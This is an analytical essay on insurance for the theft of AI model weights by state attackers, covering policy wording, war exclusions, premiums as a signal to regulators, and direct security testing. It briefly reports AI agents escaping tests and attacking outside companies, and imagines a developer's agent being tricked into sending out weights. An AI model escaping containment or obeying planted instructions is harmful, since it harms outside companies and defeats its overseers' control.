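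In March 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments on whether to change the programme to deal better with cyber losses. This is a consultation, not yet a proposal for a new backstop. Changing the certification test alone would not be enough, because the programme reimburses insurers only for losses their policies cover.

A backstop could make cover much cheaper. If the government paid all losses beyond the first $500 million without charge in the shared-event example, the insurers' average loss would fall from $100,000 to $5,000 per policy, and the return on their capital would fall from $792,000 to $39,600. The premium before expenses would drop from $892,000 to $44,600, so far more companies could afford the cover.

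But the government would then bear 95% of the average loss, and insurers would have much less reason to check their clients' defences. A government could reduce this problem by making insurers keep a share of every claim, or by requiring firms to meet security standards before they qualified. If it set standards, the government would be making the security judgement that it might have hoped to get from the insurers.

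### What the price would measure

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example, with 50 policies and a $100 million cap, faces a 2% chance each year of a war or nationwide attack that triggers the cover, and a 10% chance that a given client then claims its full $10 million limit. The average annual loss is 2% × 10% × $10 million, or $20,000 per policy. The insurer also holds $2 million of capital for each policy, which costs $160,000 a year at 8%. The annual premium before expenses is therefore $180,000.

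A client that was half as vulnerable would have an average loss of $10,000 and a premium of $170,000, a discount of less than 6%. If the chance of war doubled, every client's premium would rise by more than that, even if no one's security changed. The premium mostly reflects the capital the insurer sets aside and its view of the political situation.

A regulator would learn more from comparing two companies that bought the same coverage limit from the same insurer in the same month. The cost of capital and the chance of war would be similar for both, so any difference in price would come mainly from differences between the companies. The difference might reflect their defences, but it could just as easily reflect that one runs a power station or has an office near the fighting.

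## Would insurance pay if a state stole an AI developer's model weights?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a US data centre over the internet and copies the weights of an American developer's best model. The developer still has its own copy and its services keep running, and its security team discovers the theft three months later. An ordinary cyber policy would probably pay for part of the investigation and for some lawsuits. It would not pay for the lost value of the weights, which is probably the largest loss by far, and an exclusion for state-backed attacks might remove the rest of the cover.

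No court is known to have ruled on a claim like this, so the answer depends on how judges would interpret untested wording. Two published policies show what insurers offer. Beazley's MediaTech policy (February 2019 edition) is written for technology and media companies. Coalition (2022) is a specimen of that insurer's standard cyber policy, made out to an Arizona beef company with a limit of $1 million. A leading AI developer would negotiate its own terms and want a far higher limit, but its broker might well start from a similar form.

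### Does the theft trigger the policy?

Copying the weights is not a "data breach" under Beazley's policy, because that term covers only personal information and third parties' information, and the weights belong to the developer. But the policy also covers a "security breach". Its definition of the equivalent event at a supplier describes a failure of computer security to prevent a breach of the supplier's systems. A break-in by spies at the developer would fit a similar description.

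Coverage is less certain if an insider steals the weights. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access by an employee who steals company data. If the employee's job includes handling the weights, the insurer could argue that the access was authorized. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed insiders as a risk in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO) that it published in October 2026, along with nation-states and people who might get a job there under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

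The data centre may also belong to a cloud provider. Beazley's cover for investigations and lawsuits extends to systems that a contractor runs to store the developer's data, but its cover for restoring data applies only to systems that the developer operates itself and either owns or leases.

Both policies cover only thefts that the developer discovers while the policy is in force. If spies copy the weights in 2026 and the developer finds out in 2029, the claim falls under the 2029 policy. The insurer that assessed the developer's security and collected the premium in 2026 may no longer cover the developer by then, so insurers have less reason to worry about thefts that take years to discover.

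### Which costs would the insurer pay?

Beazley pays for an outside expert to investigate the existence, cause and scope of a data breach, but this part of the policy doesn't mention security breaches. If the spies took only the weights, Beazley could refuse to pay. But the developer wouldn't know at first what they had taken, and the policy also applies to a "reasonably suspected" data breach, so it would probably cover the expert's work until it became clear that no personal or customer data was missing. Beazley has to approve the costs in advance and doesn't cover the salaries of the developer's own security staff. Coalition pays response costs after an actual or suspected security failure as well as after a data breach.

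**Lawsuits.** Both policies pay legal costs and damages if somebody sues the developer over the break-in. This would help most if the spies had also taken customers' data. But Coalition excludes lawsuits by shareholders, who might sue if the theft hurt the share price. Directors' and officers' insurance would normally cover those lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that such policies can have broad cyber exclusions, which insurers may invoke when an AI system is involved in a security incident.

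Coalition also excludes most liability that exists only because of a contract, so a developer that had promised a business partner to keep the weights safe might itself have to pay for breaking that promise. The policy excludes injury and death too, so it would not pay damages to people hurt by an attack planned with the stolen model.

Stealing the weights doesn't stop anything from working, so the developer would have no claim for business interruption. Beazley requires an actual interruption of the business. Coalition requires an interruption of computer systems that lasts longer than a waiting period, which is eight hours in its specimen policy.

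It is harder to say whether insurance would pay if the developer stopped work after finding the theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. If a developer did this in response to a real theft, it could argue that the break-in had interrupted its business. The insurer would reply that the company had chosen to pause, and that Beazley's policy excludes "loss of market or any other consequential loss". If a court ordered the developer to shut down its systems, Coalition's policy would exclude the cost.

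### Would it pay for the lost value of the weights?

The weights are valuable largely because nobody else has them, and insurance can't make them secret again. Beazley pays to regain access to data or to replace or restore it, but the developer would still have its own copy. The policy also excludes lost profits and market share related to data, "including but not limited to trade secrets", and any other amount based on the data's value. Beazley's guidance to customers lists the value of lost data that nobody restores as an example of a cost this part of the policy doesn't cover.

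Coalition's policy does mention the "theft" of "digital assets", but it covers only "restoration costs". The developer could argue that these include the cost of training a better model to restore its lead. That would be a strained reading, since restoring an asset normally means getting a working copy back.

Coalition's policy also excludes any amount arising "directly or indirectly" from the misappropriation of a trade secret, without specifying whose secret or who took it. Model weights can be a trade secret, and copying them would be misappropriation. Read literally, the exclusion could remove coverage even for the investigator's bill. The developer would have a good argument against that reading, because the rest of the exclusion is mainly about policyholders who infringe other people's rights, and courts read exclusions narrowly. But it might have to go to court to get its money.

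One part of Coalition's policy could cover some lost income. It pays for reputational harm that results "solely and directly" from bad publicity about a security failure, after a waiting period of 14 days in the specimen policy. The developer might have a claim if customers left because they had read about the theft, but it would not have one if they left because a foreign company was selling a cheap copy of the model.

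The table uses invented figures to show how little of the total loss a policy like Beazley's might cover.

| Loss | Amount | Would the policy cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside investigators | $10 million | Yes, while the developer reasonably suspects a data breach |
| Lawsuits by customers whose data the spies also took | $20 million | Yes |
| The developer's own security staff | $5 million | No |
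| Lost value of the weights | $1 billion | No |

With a retention of $5 million, the insurer pays $25 million of a $1.035 billion loss, or about 2.4%. If the weights were worth $10 billion, it would still pay $25 million. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because the policy doesn't cover the largest loss, which is the value of the weights.

### Would the exclusion for state-backed attacks apply?

The insurer might not owe even the $25 million, because the 2023 model clauses count copying by a state as a cyber operation. The table applies the three main types of clause to the theft, using the association's clause No. 3 for type 2 and No. 4 for type 3.

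| What the insurer can prove | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about who did it | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| A state did it, but without major harm to any country | Nothing | $25 million | $25 million |
| A state did it, with major harm to US security, and the computers were in the US | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A state did it, with major harm to US security, and the computers were in Norway | Nothing | Nothing | $25 million |
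| A state did it as part of a war | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A type 1 clause is simple to apply once the insurer has shown that a state was responsible. Types 2 and 3 are much harder to apply to a peacetime theft. Because the theft would not stop an essential service, the insurer would have to rely on the other half of the Lloyd's Market Association's definition of an impacted state, which requires a major detrimental impact on a state's "security or defence".

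The insurer could compare the weights to the plans for a new fighter jet. Most people would say that spies who copied such plans had immediately harmed the country's defence, even if no war followed. The insurer could also quote the developer. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its filing that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. The insurer's case would be stronger still if the developer had called its weights vital to national security.

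The developer could reply that a general warning to investors is not evidence about a particular theft. The definition applies where an operation "has had" a major impact, and so far the theft has only created a risk. The developer could also argue that the thieves gained little. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports Gallagher Re's estimate that Chinese developers were roughly six months behind American ones. If a rival would have had a similar model in six months anyway, the harm might be too brief to count as major.

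I think the developer has the better argument in the first months after a theft, mainly because the insurer has to prove the harm and the best evidence would probably be classified.

The clause's attribution paragraph covers only who was behind the operation, so it would not help the insurer and the developer agree on how much harm was done.

The argument could also change over time. If the insurer pays and the foreign state uses the stolen model two years later to help attack American power companies, the original theft might then look like a major harm to US security. The clause gives no date by which the harm must appear and no procedure for reopening a claim.

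The Norwegian case in the table follows from the wording of the type 3 exception, which depends on where the computers are. The same theft could be covered if they were in Norway but excluded if they were in Texas, even though the harm to the United States would be the same.

The developer would probably be better off with the 2021 model clauses or Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion*, which don't mention copying. The insurer might then cite the 2021 definition of war, which includes the confiscation of property on a government's orders (quoted in Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association*, 2022), but spies who secretly copy a file don't confiscate it.

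A developer with a type 2 or 3 clause would have a reason to tell its insurer that the theft did little harm to the country, while telling the government that it was serious enough to need help. A large developer probably wouldn't change what it told the government for $25 million, but a small one that needed the money might be more tempted.

### What insurance do AI developers have?

Very little is public about AI developers' insurance. The best-known figure is from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal adds that another source put the amount significantly lower, and that all the sources agreed it fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* gives about $300 million without mentioning the dispute. Semafor's *Insurers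 grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mistakenly calls Aon the insurer; Aon is the broker that helped OpenAI find the cover.

The reports are about lawsuits over copyright and harm to users, and don't mention stolen weights. Asianet Newsable notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also have traditional business insurance. That could include a cyber policy, but the report doesn't state any limits or exclusions.

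OpenAI and Anthropic were considering paying for large lawsuits with investors' money. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was weighing a form of self-insurance funded from the roughly $60 billion it had raised, and Anthropic was already using its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement. When a company covers its own losses, no outside underwriter has to judge the risk.

Anthropic's IPO filing is the best newer source. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that the market for AI insurance is "nascent and evolving", and that the company may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms "or at all". Anthropic also warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that war and terrorism could test the limits of its business interruption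 insurance.

These warnings are weak evidence about the policies. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic as saying its insurance "may be insufficient", which would be true of almost any policy if the loss were large enough. None of these accounts identifies Anthropic's cyber insurer, the policy's limit or its exclusion for state-backed attacks.

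Anthropic could easily pay for an investigation without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes figures from the filing that add up to $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A $300 million policy would be about 0.2% of that. Anthropic also plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so the money isn't all a reserve against losses. Even so, a company this rich may reasonably decide that a cyber policy isn't worth the trouble, however good or bad its security is.

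OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that the IPO won't go ahead. Outsiders therefore still depend on press reports for information about the company's insurance.

### Does the new work on AI insurance cover theft?

Most research on AI insurance is about harm that AI systems cause, not theft from the companies that build them. The broadest survey, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether insurers expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, left this unclear or took no public position.

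Insurers specialize in different AI risks. Munich Re emphasizes models that become less accurate over time, Armilla false answers, and Coalition deepfakes. None of these specialties would help a developer whose weights a state had copied.

Leung and colleagues relied on public materials and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it. They acknowledge that this measures what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay for. Coalition, for example, advertises cover for the "theft" of "digital assets", which a developer could easily mistake for insurance against the loss of its weights.

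Gallagher Re's June 2026 report examines how insurers can price the risks of a model they can't test. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. Pocock, introducing the report, says insurers need to understand how models behave in practice. According to Risk & Insurance, the report argues that standard benchmarks weren't designed to predict real losses and can't show whether many clients would suffer the same failure at once.

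Gallagher Re's report compares the danger from such models to the period before the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, when leaked US National Security Agency hacking tools made sophisticated attacks easier. A stolen model could have a similar effect. If so, most of the claims would come from the companies attacked with it, and their insurers would pay, while the developer's own insurer might owe only for an investigation and a few lawsuits.

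Claims Journal reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley have also been reviewing their policies since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped tests and attacked outside companies. Most insurers are clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, but some are discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many companies at once.

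This work is also mainly about damage that agents do to others. But it could matter if a foreign intelligence service tricked a developer's own agent into sending out weights that the agent had permission to use. Armilla's chief executive told Reuters that the hard cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of a login. This theft would have an attacker, but the developer and its insurer could still disagree about whether anyone had broken in.

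## What would a policy tell a regulator about an AI developer's security?

A regulator could learn four things from a developer's insurance: whether it holds a policy, what the policy costs, what conditions it contains, and whether any insurer has refused to cover the developer. Each is evidence about security against state attackers only if developers that could resist such an attacker would tend to get different results from those that couldn't. With the policies sold today, a refusal over poor security is probably the most useful of the four, but it can only show that a developer's security is weak.

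### How much should a policy change the regulator's mind?

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer could resist a top-tier state attacker. Suppose also that insurers offer cover on standard terms to 80% of the developers that could and 50% of those that couldn't. Out of 100 such developers, 16 of the 20 resistant ones would get an offer, as would 40 of the 80 others. Since 16 of the 56 developers with an offer are resistant, an offer should raise the regulator's estimate to about 29%. If the insurer doesn't offer cover on standard terms, the estimate should fall to about 9% (4 out of 44).

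If insurers accept both kinds of developer equally often, the estimate stays at 20%.

A developer can weaken the signal by applying to several insurers. If five insurers judge it independently, a weak developer has a 97% chance of at least one offer, and a resistant developer is almost certain to get one. A regulator who sees only the policy the developer bought should raise its estimate that the developer is resistant from 20% to just 20.5%. To learn more from the policy, the regulator would also need to know about any refusals.

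Ten insurers may share the cover on a large policy, but if they all rely on the same application form, the regulator has something close to one opinion of the developer's security rather than ten.

### Holding a policy

Pain and Romanosky say that some firms buy cyber insurance only because a contract with a customer or supplier requires it. They also describe a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen that used US data from one of the largest insurance brokers. It found that firms with higher cyber risk, measured by past incidents or outside security scores, were more likely to buy a policy between 2019 and 2022. Having a policy could therefore be slight evidence of weak security.

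Ning then used survey data from 2021 and 2022 to separate the firms that intended to apply from those that got cover. Outside security scores did not significantly predict which firms got cover, but the firms' assessments of their own security did. Two years of data from one broker aren't conclusive, and insurers would give a leading AI developer more attention than most of these firms. But if insurers rely mainly on self-assessment, a developer that overrates its weak security should have little trouble getting a policy.

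### The price

Ning also found that security scores made little difference to what small firms paid. Insurers seemed to control their risk mainly by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms.

Woods and Moore reached a similar conclusion in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, based on nine interviews with underwriters in the Lloyd's market and a review of earlier studies. One underwriter said that keeping good logs would not earn a client close to a 10% discount, although the State Department caught Storm-0558 through good logs. In one study they cite, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators left out information security. This evidence ends in about 2019, and pricing may have improved since.

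Competition can also push prices down while the expected cost of claims rises. Hinton gives figures from Chubb for clients with revenue of at least $1 billion. Claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected cost of claims therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000 per policy, while prices across the US market were falling.

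An insurer can charge enough overall without knowing which of its clients is weak. If nine developers each have a 2% yearly chance of a loss and a tenth developer has a 20% chance, the average is 3.8%. Charging all ten for a 3.8% risk covers the insurer's expected losses, but a regulator who compares the premiums can't tell which developer is the weak one. The nine safer developers are overpaying, but another insurer can attract them with lower premiums only if it can tell that they are safer.

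### Conditions and exclusions

If an insurer excludes state-backed attacks from every policy, a regulator learns nothing about a developer from finding the exclusion in its policy. The regulator might learn something if the insurer had removed the exclusion for one developer after a special inspection, but the insurer might have removed it because the developer's broker bargained hard.

Security requirements are more promising, since a developer that breaks one could lose its cover, but Woods and Moore found few of them in contracts. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for broader cover than for a cheaper policy with more obligations. Brokers also steered applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding application procedures.

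The insurer Columbia Casualty refused to pay the hospital group Cottage Health System. The insurer said the group had used factory default settings and software too old to receive security patches, despite claiming otherwise in its application. Woods and Moore call this the first such case, and say many people thought the group should have negotiated those terms out of its contract.

Insurers have since become stricter. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says they now agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor login and endpoint detection. Most leading developers could probably meet those requirements, so a policy would tell a regulator more if it required a second person's approval before any employee could export the weights, and if the insurer checked this itself.

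### A refusal

Insurers sometimes turn firms away because their security is weak. Pain and Romanosky report that Allianz refused a financial firm because its endpoint and network protection was inadequate. Allianz also refused an airport that lacked multi-factor login for remote access, had weak backups and did little to manage its suppliers.

A refusal is stronger evidence of weak security when insurers are competing for clients, because the insurer is giving up a premium it wants. But an insurer may also refuse an AI developer because it lacks the capital for the coverage limit the developer wants, or because it avoids AI companies altogether. Trout notes that insurers have balked at covering OpenAI and Anthropic for multibillion-dollar lawsuits, which has little to do with how well either company protects its model weights.

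The regulator would therefore need to see the insurer's reasons. It also can't infer a refusal from the lack of a policy, since the developer may never have applied.

### Small limits, secret findings and rich developers

An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, but a stolen model could do far more harm to other people. Suppose a $10 million precaution would lower the chance of a theft by one percentage point. With a $300 million limit, the precaution saves the insurer at most $3 million on average, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it or risk losing the client by insisting on it. But if the theft would cause $50 billion of harm, the precaution saves society $500 million on average. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call catastrophes with losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and think ordinary private insurance can hardly cover them.

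Insurers and their clients may keep secret the findings from real attacks as well as the terms of the policy. Trout says that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings, even with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Pain and Romanosky add that involving outside suppliers can discourage investigators from writing formal reports. So after a theft, the insurer's file might contain much less than the regulator hoped.

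Trout also expects major AI companies to insure themselves through captives, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. If they do, a regulator who relied on insurers would learn least about some of the companies with the most valuable weights.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurers could still be useful if they persuade developers to improve their defences. The evidence that they persuade ordinary firms to do so is encouraging but mostly weak.

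Pain and Romanosky cite a Sophos survey in which 76% of companies said they had invested more in security to apply for cyber insurance. In another, by Delinea, 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, and buying a product doesn't prove a firm is harder to break into. A third survey, by the insurance broker Howden, found that 35% of insured firms thought such services had improved their ability to respond to attacks, compared with 15% of uninsured firms. Firms that care more about security may be more likely to buy insurance, which could explain the gap.

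The insurer Resilience also describes a veterinary medicine company that went from immature controls to a full security programme after an insurer gave it a prioritized list of improvements. Resilience had an incentive to choose a success story, so this case may not be typical.

Ning's study has a more reliable result in insurers' favour. It found no evidence that firms became riskier after buying insurance, judged by their security scores or how often they had incidents. So the common worry that insured firms become careless may be exaggerated, at least for ordinary cyber risks.

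Woods and Moore think insurers' main success is the help they provide after an attack, such as lawyers and investigators. This help reduces what the insurer has to pay, and its benefit is easier to see than the benefit of preventing an attack. After a theft of weights, investigators could find out how the attackers got in and perhaps prevent a second theft, but they couldn't get the stolen copy back.

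Discounts probably do less to improve security. Woods and Moore compare the idea that they improve it to claiming that cheap student cinema tickets encourage people to go to university. A sensible firm will already have bought any protection worth its cost, because the firm gains more from it than the insurer, which covers only part of the loss.

Their objection is especially strong for model weights. In the earlier theft example, the developer lost more than $1 billion and the insurer paid $25 million. If the prospect of losing $1 billion doesn't persuade the developer to protect its weights, a small premium discount from an insurer with much less at stake is unlikely to.

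Trout's best reply is that an insurer sometimes gains from a precaution in ways that a single client doesn't. A fireproof house protects the neighbours too, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection. An insurer that covered every leading developer would likewise have a reason to fix a weakness in a supplier they all used. But no insurer gains from the public benefit of keeping a dangerous model away from a hostile state unless it would have to pay for the harm.

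Improving clients' security is also different from measuring it. If an insurer gets every developer to adopt the same minimum protections, they all become safer, but a regulator learns less from knowing that one of them met the insurer's requirements.

### Proposals to govern AI through insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, supported the work. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the work but could gain from a larger AI insurance market. The company also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has more than 30 contributors but only one co-author from GovAI, so neither publication is an official GovAI plan.

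Trout argues that simply requiring AI companies to buy insurance could achieve very little. If the law asked for limits of about $100 million, allowed exclusions for catastrophes and accepted captives, the largest companies would insure themselves and other insurers would exclude the worst risks. Instead, he wants a requirement that applies only to the few most advanced developers, with these features:

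- limits of about $2 billion or more;
- no exclusions for named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure;
- no captives, and only insurers with a high financial rating.

Ordinary insurers probably couldn't meet that demand. From conversations with them, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that cover well above $500 million would probably be unavailable. He hopes the developers would respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Otherwise, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

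A mutual could employ engineers from the developers, who know more about protecting weights than most underwriters do. Each developer would also have a reason to complain about a careless member, since they would all share the cost of its losses. But members might go easy on one another, or be reluctant to show their defences to a competitor's engineers. Trout's examples of catastrophes also do not include the theft of weights, so lawmakers would have to add it.

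Trout also responds to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can price the risks of individual AI companies. He concedes that this will be hard, but argues that premiums based on size and sector would still discourage companies from expanding recklessly. That might be a good reason to require insurance, but a regulator couldn't use such premiums to tell which of two similar developers is more secure.

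Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, because no private tester could produce them. These scores would measure how much a model could help with tasks such as cyberattacks or building biological weapons, not how well the developer protects it. A government could share the results of security tests in the same way. But then the insurer would learn about state attackers from the government, whereas a regulator would want to learn about them from the insurer.

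Other researchers also want compulsory cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends it for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some harms, under which a company must pay even if it was not careless. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that making every developer buy cover would stop the safer ones from dropping out and leaving insurers with the riskier ones.

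California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the AI law that Trout discusses in most detail, protects whistleblowers and requires major AI companies to tell the government what safeguards they have. As he describes it, the government relies on the developers' own reports rather than an insurer's judgement. An earlier California bill, which was vetoed, would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes. That might have given liability insurers more reason to examine developers, but it is different from asking insurers to certify the developers' security.

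Insurance documents could help a regulator check what a developer reports to the government about its security. If the developer told the government it had a safeguard but told its insurer something different, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. The application form might be more useful for this than the policy itself.

### What nuclear insurers do differently

American Nuclear Insurers sells only to the nuclear power industry and has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. Trout explains that they regularly inspect power plants and give each one an "Engineering Rating Factor", which affects its premium. To use invented numbers, if the standard premium were $1 million, a plant with a factor of 0.8 would pay $800,000 and one with a factor of 1.2 would pay $1.2 million. A regulator could learn something from that difference, because the same insurer inspected both plants.

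Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. In the 1970s, they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years or so, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate would mean an incident every four years, and the government's one every 200. Trout says the insurers were roughly right. This is good evidence that people with money at stake can make better estimates than a government, but the estimate covered the whole industry, so it doesn't show that insurers could identify the most dangerous plant.

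Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers some of the credit, but he also says their work supplements public efforts, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that make nuclear insurance work.

First, nuclear plant operators can't shop around for a more lenient inspector, because they must carry certain insurance and American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of it. A monopoly also lets the insurer invest in a client's safety without worrying that a competitor will then offer that client a lower price.

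The law also makes clear who pays after a nuclear accident, because it holds one party responsible regardless of fault. In the United States, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. By contrast, if a state stole an AI model and used it in an attack, the victims might have to persuade a court that the developer was to blame for the attack.

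Serious nuclear accidents are also much harder to hide than the theft of model weights. A damaged reactor stops producing power and may release radiation, but a developer whose weights have been copied can carry on as before. Nuclear insurers therefore get better feedback on their mistakes.

An attacker can also learn what inspectors check and attack somewhere else, which a failing pump can't do. Trout points out that AI has one advantage over nuclear power, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system but can't cause a meltdown to see what happens. The hired attackers described earlier could test a developer's defences in the same way.

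### A policy that would be more informative

A policy designed to inform a regulator would have to expressly cover theft by a state. It could pay a fixed sum whenever an independent investigator found that an outsider had copied the weights. The parties then wouldn't have to agree on the value of the weights or prove who had taken them. The policy should also cover any theft that happened during its term and was discovered within, say, ten years, so that the insurer that judged the defences would pay for its mistakes.

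The policy's limit would have to be large enough to justify a thorough examination. In the earlier example, the strong developer has a 2% chance of theft each year and the weak developer has a 20% chance, and 30% of thefts are discovered.

| Amount the insurer pays for a theft | Average yearly payout, strong developer | Average yearly payout, weak developer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
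| $25 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $1.35 million |
| $1 billion | $6 million | $60 million | $54 million |

An insurer wouldn't spend $10 million on a test to avoid a pricing mistake of $1.35 million a year, but it might do so to avoid one of $54 million.

A developer that expected to receive $1 billion after a theft might become less careful. To avoid this, the insurer could pay the money into a fund for people harmed by the stolen model. But then few developers would choose to buy the policy, so the government would probably have to require it.

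The insurer would also need testers who understand how states operate, such as former intelligence officers. They should be free to go beyond network attacks and test, for example, whether a planted employee could reach the weights. The insurer could offer better terms to developers that passed and refuse to cover those whose weights the testers copied unnoticed.

The regulator should see the full policy, the test reports, and every quote and refusal the developer received. Otherwise, a developer that four insurers had refused could show the regulator only the acceptance from a fifth. However, clients already withhold information from insurers for fear of a higher price, and they would have even more reason to do so if the regulator could read what they disclosed. Penalties for false answers would help, as would letting the testers inspect the systems directly.

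Even with all of these features, the insurer would save $1 billion if nobody found out about a theft, although it would rather prevent the theft in the first place. The developer may also want to keep the theft quiet, so the regulator would need someone else to keep the access logs and look for signs of copying.

### Could the regulator commission the tests directly?

A regulator could hire the same testers without involving an insurer. It would then get their findings, which are far more useful than a premium. For example, the testers might report that they started with an ordinary employee's laptop and copied the weights within nine days without anyone noticing.

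A test would probably be much cheaper than a policy, too. If an insurer set aside $1 billion for a single policy and investors wanted an 8% return, the capital alone would cost $80 million a year, eight times the price of a $10 million test. The extra cost might be worthwhile if the policy also compensated victims, but not if its only purpose were to get an opinion on the developer's security.

Direct testing would also expose the results to fewer people. A report on how to steal a model's weights would be valuable to a hostile state, and sharing it with a broker, several insurers and their reinsurers would give that state more places to steal it from.

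The best argument for involving an insurer is still its financial stake, which testers on a fixed fee would not share. Officials may also be reluctant to fail an important company. The regulator could partly offset these problems by hiring two competing teams of testers, paying a bonus to any team that reached the model weights, and requiring new tests on a fixed schedule.

Direct tests are therefore the better way to judge whether weights are secure against a state. If the government also wants developers to be able to pay for the harm a theft causes, it could require insurance and give the insurer a summary of the test results to help it set the price.
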